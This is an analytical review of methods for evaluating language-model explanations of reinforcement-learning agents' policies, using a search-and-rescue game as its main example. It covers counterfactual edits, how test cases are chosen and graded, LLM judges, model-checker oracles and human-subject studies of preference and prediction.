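Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that runs such tests on language models in large numbers. It works in four steps:

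1. Collect 30 responses from the model to each of tens of thousands of prompts.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour.
3. Let an investigating model edit the prompt in five to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have an independent judge check how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function that produces random numbers. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range but did not work that way in the program. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses.

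Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably wrong in part. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each was an idea the investigating model had chosen to test.

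One way to test whether an explanation helps is to compare a predictor that has it with one that has only the original conversation. GPT-4's predictions in the rescue game lack this comparison because every prediction followed an explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison for three tools that describe what is happening inside a model, none improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8. The overall result was the same for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

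Explanations can make predictions worse. In one experiment, explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong. A bad explanation does more harm to a reader who could have worked out the answer alone.

In older tests of this kind, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and ask whether the model's answer would change without it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only two on a broader set of questions. Success with one kind of planted cause is evidently weak evidence of success with others, and the same may be true across policies.

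These tests concern language models' own responses, and some of the work is about models predicting themselves, so the results do not carry over directly to a model that explains a robot. However, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and each other, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An outside explainer with the same evidence may therefore not be at much of a disadvantage.

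### Moving the rubble

The same method would be easy to use in the rescue game, since the researchers already put the agents in new states to build the surrogate trees. But the edits have to make the policies choose different actions. Deleting the rubble alone would not be enough, because a Rescue engineer might then go east anyway to explore.

Suppose there is rubble to the east of an engineer, along with all the unexplored rooms, and both Search and Rescue would send it east. Two edits distinguish the three policies:

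| Edit | Search | Rescue | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the rubble to the west | Still goes east | Goes west | Keeps to its route |
| Make the rooms to the west the only unexplored ones | Goes west | Still goes east | Keeps to its route |

This would correct both misleading results for the Fixed agent. The explanation that the agent is heading for rubble wrongly implies that it will turn round when the rubble moves, whereas the explanation that it follows a set route correctly implies that neither edit will change what it does.

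Testing explanations by editing the map also has limits. A trained network may behave strangely in a state that did not occur during training, so its response to an artificial map may reveal little about its normal policy. Hand-written policies do not have this problem. The explanation "it follows a set route" would also pass every such test even if the reader had no idea what the route was, so it would still be worth asking the reader where the agent goes next.

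## How test cases are chosen and graded

An explainer that scores 90% on one set of cases with one grader could score very differently with other states, a stricter rule for missing explanations, or a different grader.

### The mix of states

A third of the Search and Rescue cases that Zhang and colleagues graded were ambiguous states, regardless of how often such states occur in play. This is sensible if the aim is to test whether GPT-4 can tell Search from Rescue, because a random sample might contain few states that require the distinction. But this proportion also affects the overall score.

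If wₖ is the share of states of kind k and aₖ is the accuracy on them, the overall accuracy is Σ wₖaₖ. Changing the shares can even reverse a comparison. When GPT-4 had to name a Search agent's exact goal, State prompts did better in short-term states and Path prompts did better in the other two groups. The next table applies the published accuracies to different mixes, with the remaining states split equally between long-term and ambiguous:

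| Share of short-term states | Path, exact goal | State, exact goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 33% (as tested) | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.77 |

State overtakes Path when short-term states make up about 52% of the test. For the strategy of Search agents, Path was ahead in all three groups, so the mix affects only the size of its lead.

The choice of environment can also affect how models compare. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) had seven language models explain the actions of trained agents in Lunar Lander and in Cartpole, a simpler game in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They picked 15 states from each game and graded the soundness of each explanation from 0 to 2. With a standard step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o averaged 1.78 in Cartpole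 and 1.05 in Lunar Lander, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 2.00 in both. A test in Cartpole alone would have shown little difference between the two models.

### Policies with known goals

Zhang and colleagues used hand-written policies in all three games so that a program could read the agent's goal from its rules and generate the correct answer.

The disadvantage is that such policies are easy to put into words. Each policy in the rescue game can be described in one sentence, using words (rubble, victims, unexplored rooms) that are already in the prompt's description of the game. A trained network might weigh distance against the chance of finding a victim, or follow a pattern that has no name. The State and No BR instructions describe the agent to GPT-4 as a neural network, but none of the agents in the graded tests was a neural network. The same prompts would probably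 do worse on real networks.

A possible compromise is to train agents with a reward the researchers choose, such as one for visiting the rooms in a certain order. The researchers would then know which behaviour they had rewarded, though a trained agent does not always end up pursuing exactly that.

### Cases without an explanation

Because the Path method skips moves on which the surrogate tree and the agent disagree, it removes cases from the test. The engineer's Search tree matches the agent on 82.94% of actions, so about 17% of that engineer's moves get no explanation. If these count as failures, an accuracy of 0.90 on the explained cases becomes:

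0.8294 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

The overall accuracy of 0.75 is only an estimate, because the 0.90 comes from ambiguous states and covers the engineer and the medic together, while the 82.94% comes from whole games. It is also the lowest possible value. If every skipped case would have received a correct explanation, the overall accuracy would be 0.75 + 0.17 = 0.92.

Counting skipped cases as failures affects some policies more than others. In ambiguous states, Path prompts had a strategy accuracy of 0.90 for both Search and Rescue. With this adjustment, averaged across the engineer's and medic's trees, accuracy falls to 0.77 for Search and 0.83 for Rescue. Accuracy for Fixed doesn't change, because its trees always matched the agent. In BabyAI, the method would skip a quarter of all moves.

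The skipped moves are unlikely to be a random sample. If a tree gets a move wrong because it has no memory, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the reason for that move is also hard to see from the current state. People may be especially likely to ask about such moves, so an explainer that skips them could be less useful than you would expect from its accuracy.

The State and No BR prompts don't need a tree and can cover every move. If No BR's accuracy stayed at 0.70 on the skipped ambiguous Rescue states, Path's lead there would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 13. Path would still be far ahead in ambiguous Search states, where the other two prompts never identified the strategy.

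Skipping is reasonable in a working system, since giving no explanation is often better than giving a wrong one. A test should report accuracy on explained cases and the share of cases explained. The leave-one-policy-out test would largely avoid the problem, because the tree does not depend on the worked examples, so the same moves would be skipped with every prompt.

### What 20 cases can show

Researchers usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p̂ on n cases as:

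p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve, so it works badly for small samples. For 18 correct answers out of 20, it gives an upper limit of 1.03. For none out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the accuracy were certain to be zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between three and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

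[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct out of 20 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
| 14 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 18 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 |

The main result of the rescue experiment holds despite this. For ambiguous Search states, the Wilson intervals for Path (18 correct) and State (none correct) are far apart. Even if we also count skipped cases as failures, the interval for the Search engineer is about 0.58 to 0.81, still well above 0.16.

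Smaller differences are much less certain. In short-term Search states, GPT-4 named the exact goal in 14 cases with Path and 19 with State. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.09 if we treat the two sets of explanations as independent. State's advantage there could be due to chance, and so could the reversal in the first table. The September 2023 test was smaller, with only ten explanations per policy, so even if Zhang and colleagues had found no false statements for a policy, the true rate could have been as high as 28%.

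These intervals account only for chance in which states the researchers sampled, not for how the results might change with a different expert grading the explanations or different worked examples in the prompt. They are also too narrow if several of the 20 states came from the same game.

### Ranked first by GPT-4o

To compare four explainers in three games, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the explanations, using 100 samples. For each sample:

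1. A program fills in a template with the agent's true strategy and goal.
2. GPT-4o receives this answer, a single criterion such as correctness, and one explainer's Path, State and No BR explanations in random order.
3. GPT-4o ranks the three explanations from best to worst, and a program records which came first.

The random order prevents GPT-4o from favouring a prompt because of its position. Any preference GPT-4o has for one model's style should not matter much either, because the same model wrote all three explanations.

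A ranking always puts one explanation first, even if all three are wrong. For agents following Rescue, GPT-4o ranked the Path explanation first for correctness in 68% of cases when Starling wrote the explanations and 50% when GPT-4 did. Starling's figure may be higher only because its State and No BR explanations were worse than GPT-4's, so the difference does not show that Starling, the much smaller model, explained Rescue better.

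The definition of correctness was also lenient. An explanation could add information as long as it did not contradict the template, so one that invented a victim in a room the template did not mention might still be graded correct. The main rankings include Search and Rescue but not Fixed, the policy that GPT-4 found strangest.

It would be more informative to have GPT-4o mark each explanation as right or wrong against the template, if it can do so reliably.

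### How far model judges agree with people

Belouadah and colleagues compared the scores that human experts and language models gave to 198 explanations of Lunar Lander moves. They used three model judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and took the majority score, or the highest if all three disagreed. The judges received the game state, the action and its effects, and a list of how much each part of the state had contributed to the agent's decision.

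Each explanation received two scores, each from 0 to 2. Soundness is whether the explanation fits the game's mechanics and the agent's objective, and fidelity is whether it mentions the parts of the state that most influenced the decision. The judges' scores exactly matched the experts' in 76.3% of cases for soundness and 72.2% for fidelity.

This sounds better than it is. The experts had given the top soundness score to 148 of the 198 explanations, so a judge that always answered "sound" would have matched them in 74.7% of cases. The equivalent figure for fidelity is 70.7%. The researchers point out this imbalance and also report weighted kappa, which corrects for it:

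κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 4

Oᵢⱼ is how often the experts gave score i and the judges gave score j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a disagreement of two points count four times as much as a disagreement of one. A judge that always answered "sound" would have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement would give 1. The three judges reached 0.627 for soundness and 0.611 for fidelity, well above what they would have scored by repeating the most common answer.

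The judges were weakest at identifying bad explanations. Of the 38 that the experts considered unsound, the judges recognised 25 and gave seven the top score. They recognised only one of the 12 partly sound explanations. Belouadah and colleagues found that fluent text with a few correct details tended to get full marks even if the rest was vague. In other cases the judges took the wording too literally, for instance treating "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt".

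To test the judges on more bad explanations, the researchers inserted typical mistakes into correct ones. This raised the number of unsound explanations from 38 to 95, of which the judges recognised 76 (80%). If their verdicts on the original 38 stayed the same, they caught 51 of the 57 new ones (89%), compared with 66% of the originals. Planted mistakes seem easier to spot than the mistakes explainers actually make. The kappa of 0.77 in the paper's abstract is higher than either figure for the original explanations and probably comes from this enlarged set.

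The scoring rules would also cause a problem with unexpected policies. They count it as unsound to say that the agent pushes left "to move away from the pad", because this contradicts the goal of landing there. If an agent had learned to avoid the pad, that explanation would be true but would still score 0. The rule works in this study because all the agents were trained to land. If it were applied to Search engineers, with rescue given as the objective, it could reward the same assumption that misled GPT-4.

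*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) suggests that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the question it is asked. The paper tested three judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. An exact check established whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. The judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct (4 or 5 out of 5). But when one explanation passed the check and another failed, they rated the one that passed higher only 56% to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. One judge, Luna, did far better when asked whether the change would work, reaching 96%. In the rescue game, it may therefore be better to ask a judge which room an explanation names as the target, and let a program compare the answer with the agent's true target.

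A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 for three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 for five crowdworkers. A similar difference could arise in the rescue game, where a judge that assumes Rescue would agree more with people who share this assumption than with an expert who knows the policy.

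Exact agreement can also understate how good a judge is. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) notes that the experts' median rating for fluency was the top mark for 86% of such summaries. Gemma 3 matched the experts' mark in only 13% of cases and Qwen 3.5 in 25%, mostly because they were stricter. Their unrounded scores still had a modest positive correlation with the experts' ratings.

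### Exact answers from a model checker

Gross and Spieker don't need a judge, because their test oracle is a probabilistic model checker, a program that works through every state an environment can reach and calculates the probability of a given outcome. For each state s and action a, it computes three quantities:

- V(s) is the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal from s under any policy.
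- Q(s, a) is the same probability if the agent takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards.
- D(s) is the lowest possible probability of ending up in an unsafe state.

Suppose an agent on slippery ice moves right. It reaches the goal with probability 0.8, slides into a hole with probability 0.1, and otherwise lands on a safe tile from which the best chance of success is 0.9. Then Q(s, right) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.89. If no other action has a higher value, "right" is a correct answer to "Which action is best?"

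There are ten types of question. A bottleneck is a state that every successful run must pass through. A dead end is a state from which success is impossible, so V(s) = 0.

| Question | What makes a case difficult |
| --- | --- |
| How likely is success from this state? | The probability is close to one half |
| Is this state a bottleneck? | It lies on many paths |
| Which action is best? | Few of the available actions are best |
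| Which action is worst? | Few of the available actions are worst |
| How do all the actions rank? | Two neighbouring actions have similar values |
| Does this group of states contain a bottleneck? | A state in the group lies on many paths |
| Does this group contain a dead end? | It doesn't, but success is very unlikely from one of its states |
| Which of two states is more promising? | Their chances of success are similar |
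| Which of two states is safer? | Their levels of danger are similar |
| Which of two states is the bottleneck? | The other state also lies on many paths |

A program gives each possible case a difficulty score δ. For the best action, the formula is:

δ = 1 − |A*(s)| / |Act(s)|

Act(s) is the set of available actions and A*(s) is the set of best ones. If one action out of four is best, δ = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If three out of four are tied for best, δ = 0.25. For each type of question, the program selects the cases with the highest scores, up to 20.

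The seven environments were a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle, a water-measuring puzzle, a delivery task, a stock market, a job-scheduling problem and a dam. Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, passed 85% of the tests, and the mid-sized Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed 43%, compared with 51% for a program that answered at random.

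### How the selection affects these pass rates

The result for the smallest model depends on how the cases were selected. Gemma 3 1B passed 55% of randomly chosen cases, and the random program passed 54%. Gross and Spieker conclude that the difficult cases exposed a weakness in the model.

Another possible cause is a handful of questions with very few cases. In four of the environments, every score for "which state is more promising" and "which state is safer" is exactly 0 or 1, even for the random program. Each of these scores therefore probably rests on a single pair of states, but it counts as much in the average as a question with 20 cases. On the difficult cases, the random program got six of the eight right and Gemma 3 1B got one. The last column below leaves these eight scores out:

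| Model | Difficult cases | Random cases | Difficult cases without the eight scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Random answers | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The two larger models remain clearly ahead, but Gemma 3 1B is no longer below chance, so the safer conclusion is that it did about as well as guessing.

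The averages also do not show how much pass rates varied between environments. Qwen3.5 passed 99% of the tests on the river-crossing puzzle, a famous problem that was probably in its training data, but only 59% in job scheduling, where Gemma 4 31B passed 64%.

Choosing difficult cases is still a good idea, although its overall effect was modest. It lowered the score in 75 of 220 comparisons, raised it in 61 and made no difference in 84. The delivery task is the clearest example of why it can matter. With randomly chosen states, the random program named a best action 90% of the time, and all three language models scored 95%. Most actions in those states must have been equally good, so the question hardly tested anything. With difficult states, the random program's score fell to 20%, while the models scored between 75% and 90%.

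The random program's expected score on the best-action question depends on which states Gross and Spieker choose, although they write that it does not, because the chance of guessing a best action is exactly 1 − δ. A pass rate on this question therefore means little without the chance level for the same cases. The grading of the first question is also unclear. The stated rule requires exactly the right probability, which a random program would almost never give. The random program still scored between 0.40 and 0.75, so the grading apparently gave partial credit.

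### From optimal play to a particular policy

Gross and Spieker consider knowledge of the environment necessary because an explainer that wrongly treated rubble as blocking movement would invent detours for Search, Rescue and Fixed agents alike. "Necessary" is slightly too strong for some of their questions, since one can see that an agent follows a set route without knowing the best move.

Two explainers could both answer every test question correctly, one by reading the agent's behaviour carefully and the other by assuming that every agent acts optimally. The second would be wrong about any agent with an unusual policy, so a perfect score is not sufficient to show that an explainer generalises to unseen policies.

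The same tool could test more directly whether an explainer recognises a policy. Gross and Spieker note that a model checker can also analyse an environment under one fixed policy, though their experiment did not include such questions. The checker could calculate, for example, the probability that an engineer clears no rubble until the agents have explored every room. That probability is 1 for a Search engineer and usually 0 for a Rescue engineer. Other researchers already use model checkers to verify trained policies, so the agent would not have to be hand-written. In a small environment, the checker could give exact answers about how a neural network behaves, even if nobody knew its strategy in advance.

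There are two obstacles. First, Gross and Spieker's method assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, so for an engineer that picks a room and sticks to it, the state would have to include the chosen room. Second, a model checker can evaluate only precise statements, so a person or another language model would first have to translate "the engineer seems to be prioritising exploration" into a formula. If the translation were wrong, the model checker would give an exact result for a different claim.

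## What human readers notice and prefer

All three versions of the search-and-rescue paper include studies with human participants. These participants could in principle catch a mistaken strategy that someone checking only the stated facts would miss.

| Date | Participants | Task | Results separated by policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 32 | Choose the more helpful of two explanations | No |
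| September 2023 | 5 | Ask follow-up questions in a chat window | Yes |
| November 2023 | 40 | Choose the more helpful of two explanations | No |
| November 2023 | 10 | Ask follow-up questions in a chat window | Yes |
| April 2025 | 29 | Predict the next action, compare explanations and mark errors | No |

### Choosing the more helpful explanation

In September 2023, Zhang and colleagues showed 32 people ten moves each, five by the medic and five by the engineer. For each move, participants compared GPT-4's Path explanation with a template that listed the conditions on the decision path, and with a human-written explanation. They significantly preferred GPT-4's explanations to the template, and did not prefer the human-written ones to GPT-4's.

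The result for the template is weak evidence about correctness, because GPT-4 had the same conditions to work from and participants may have preferred a few readable sentences to a long list. The study also pooled all the moves, so it does not show how people reacted to an unexpected policy.

For the larger study in November 2023, Zhang and colleagues added State explanations and collected 1,106 answers from 40 people. The human expert who wrote the comparison texts knew exactly how each agent behaved, unlike the expert who wrote the worked examples in the prompt. Participants preferred Path to both State and Template, and again did not prefer the human-written explanations to Path. The binomial test treats every answer as independent, but each person gave about 28 answers, and someone who likes short explanations will tend to keep choosing them. The evidence is therefore weaker than 1,106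 answers would suggest.

Participants in this study could also see what the agent did next. This should help with unexpected policies, since a reader who sees the engineer walk past the rubble can tell that it was not going there to clear the rubble. Some of Path's lead over State may have come from readers who noticed such mistakes. Checking this would require the answers for ambiguous Search states, where State explanations never identified the strategy, but the researchers report only the total.

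### Questions about an agent that explores first

The two chat studies are the only ones with separate results for each policy. In September 2023, five people each saw four moves with GPT-4's explanations and could ask GPT-4 about them. In November, ten people had five minutes with the chat window and gave 40 answers in all. In both studies, participants mostly found the chat helpful when the agent explored first. When the agent helped immediately, as both people and GPT-4 often assumed it would, the original explanation was usually enough.

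In November, most of the participants' messages asked for clarification, posed a "what if" question or requested a shorter answer. Nobody tested whether people understood the agent better afterwards. In the published exchange about the medic that ignored a victim, GPT-4 suggested that a "flaw or limitation" in the medic's algorithm could be the cause. But a medic that follows Search leaves victims until later by design. A participant could find GPT-4's answer helpful and wrongly conclude that the medic was faulty.

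These participants read Path explanations, which usually identified Search correctly, so the explanations clashed with their expectations and gave them a reason to ask questions. If GPT-4's explanation had wrongly described the engineer as going to clear rubble, it would have matched their expectations. Follow-up questions therefore seem most useful when a correct explanation surprises the reader. They are probably much less useful when the explanation and the reader's expectations contain the same error, which is the main danger with an unseen policy.

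### Predicting the agent's next move

The 2025 study tested whether explanations helped people predict an agent's actions. The 29 participants, mostly college students, watched an animation of an agent's recent moves without being told its policy and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything they thought was false and predicted again.

Participants made significantly more accurate predictions with Path explanations than with State explanations, Template explanations or no explanation. The size of the advantage is less clear, because the paper's main text and appendix attach the same three odds ratios to different comparisons. The odds here are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In both versions, the ratio is at least 4 in every comparison and at least 14 against State. If people were right 30% of the time with State explanations,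 a ratio of 14 would raise that to about 86% with Path.

In both versions, Path's advantage over State is also larger than its advantage over no explanation. State explanations may therefore have made people's predictions worse, though the researchers did not test this. The comparison with no explanation is imperfect because people always made their predictions without an explanation first, so they had more time to think about the case before their second attempt.

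Path and human-written explanations led to about equally accurate predictions. The statistical test used only the 16 pairs in which a participant was right with one kind of explanation and wrong with the other. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. A significant result would have needed a split of at least 13 to 3, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

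The researchers again combined the policies. Explanations should help most with Search and Fixed agents, because people can often predict a Rescue agent from their own assumptions. But the tutorial may have weakened those assumptions. One of its slides showed an explanation that a medic was going to rescue a victim, with a note that the medic had then walked past. Participants therefore knew, unlike somebody meeting a new robot, that an agent might ignore victims.

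### Preference and prediction come apart

The same 29 people also compared pairs of explanations on a five-point scale. Their preferences differed from those in November 2023, and from what helped them predict:

| Path compared with | Preference, November 2023 | Preference, 2025 | Prediction, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template | Path preferred | Path preferred | Path better |
| State | Path preferred | No significant difference | Path better |
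| Human-written | Human not preferred | Human preferred | No significant difference |

The two results for State may not contradict each other. The 2025 comparison used 81 ratings and had an effect size of 0.06 in favour of Path. A rough 95% interval is −0.16 to 0.28, so people may still have had a modest preference for Path. The tasks also differed, because the 2025 participants had to look for errors before they chose.

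In the 2025 study, participants showed no clear preference between Path and State explanations, although Path explanations helped them predict far better. They preferred human-written explanations to Path but predicted about equally well with either. If the researchers had collected only preferences, they would have concluded that State explanations were nearly as good as Path and that human-written ones were better than both.

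Follow-up interviews suggest one reason. Some participants recognised that a State explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but still rated it as highly as the Path explanation or higher. They argued that the State explanation could be valid for an agent with a different policy. The researchers concluded that people tend to be "overly generous" in accepting explanations.

The participants judged whether the explanation was a reasonable account of the move, not whether it was true of this agent. It was reasonable, because a Rescue engineer would make the same move in an ambiguous state. But almost any mistaken explanation is correct for some other policy, so readers who judge this way will accept most mistakes about an unseen policy.

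### Errors that readers missed

In November 2023, about half of the State explanations contained a false statement or faulty reasoning. Participants preferred Path to State by a similar margin whether or not the State explanation contained an error, so they either did not notice the errors or did not mind them.

In the 2025 study, researchers tried to separate these possibilities by asking participants to mark errors. The participants' marks had no significant relationship with the real errors (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61), and they even marked errors in Template explanations, which contained none. The researchers concluded that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. This is a little too strong, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to 10, so the data do not rule out that people were quite good at it. The study does show that nobody should count on readers to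 find the errors.

The real errors had no significant effect on how well people predicted the next action. A false statement about a distant room may not matter if the explanation is right about where the engineer is heading. The errors affected preference in only one comparison, where errors in a Path explanation made people less likely to prefer it to the template (p = 0.04). This was one of several tests, so the result could easily be due to chance.

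Participants had little chance of spotting a mistaken strategy during the prediction task, although it is a more serious error than a false detail. They were asked to mark only incorrect information, not faulty reasoning, because they could not yet see the agent's future actions. Someone reading an explanation of a new agent while it is still acting cannot see them either.

### Confidence without accuracy

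Other studies have found a similar gap between what people think of an explanation and what they learn from it. Admoni and colleagues, for example, found that 75.5% of participants preferred text summaries to videos, although the text did not make them significantly better at recognising an agent.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the problem of unexpected policies. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants read or watched explanations of an agent's decisions, none written by a language model, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

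Two of the four methods show how little people's ratings reveal:

| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |

People felt they understood the written descriptions almost as well as the videos, but learned hardly anything from them about the goal. When they were very confident in an answer based on a written description, they were right only 21% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

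With the written descriptions, participants chose "survive" 144 times out of 400 and "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was correct in 100 cases. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe the agent was playing sensibly. When the explanation instead forecast the agent's rewards, participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life in 50.5% of cases. They could recognise it by the minus sign, since no other agent had negative rewards. People can recognise a strange goal if the explanation contains clear evidence of it, much as GPT-4 could recognise Search from a decision path.

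Ratings may be least informative when an explanation is partly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated AI classified graphs. Highlighting marked the part of each graph that supposedly determined the answer, and it overlapped the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but their own ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Some also predicted well while describing the wrong pattern. These findings are exploratory and concern highlighted graphs, not written explanations. If they also apply to written explanations, high ratings would be a poor guide to explanations of unseen policies, which are especially likely to be partly wrong.

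Language models' explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. For Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, half of which were wrong. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations below. The acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy figures:

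| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

There were 25 people in each condition and about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Still, presenting both sides is an obvious thing to try in the rescue game. In an ambiguous state, the explainer could give the cases for Search and Rescue, and say what the engineer would do next under each. Readers who assume Rescue would then at least know Search was possible.

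### What approval can show

Readers' approval can show that an explanation is clear and seems to fit the moves they watched. It is better evidence that the explanation is correct when readers also see what the agent does afterwards. None of these studies measured approval of explanations for an unseen policy.

The trouble with using approval for this purpose is that readers and explainers can share the same assumption. Suppose readers approve 90% of explanations that say the engineer is helping at once and 70% of those that say it is exploring, whatever the engineer is really doing:

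| Engineer's policy | Approval of the correct explanation | Approval of the wrong explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue | 90% | 70% |
| Search | 70% | 90% |

Readers' approval would look like a good measure of correctness in a study of Rescue engineers, but it would favour the wrong explanation for Search engineers. An explainer that does not recognise an unseen policy is likely to fall back on the explanation that seems sensible, which is also the one readers are most likely to approve.

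The researchers reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and the prediction results give this some support for the policies they tested. But the results also show that people's preferences did not indicate how useful an explanation was, so usefulness has to be measured by what people can do with it.

Whether an inaccurate explanation is still useful depends on which part of it is wrong. A medic can work well with an engineer even if it wrongly predicts which unexplored room the engineer will visit next. But if it wrongly believes the engineer is about to clear some rubble, it may wait by the rubble for a victim to appear while the engineer explores the rest of the building.
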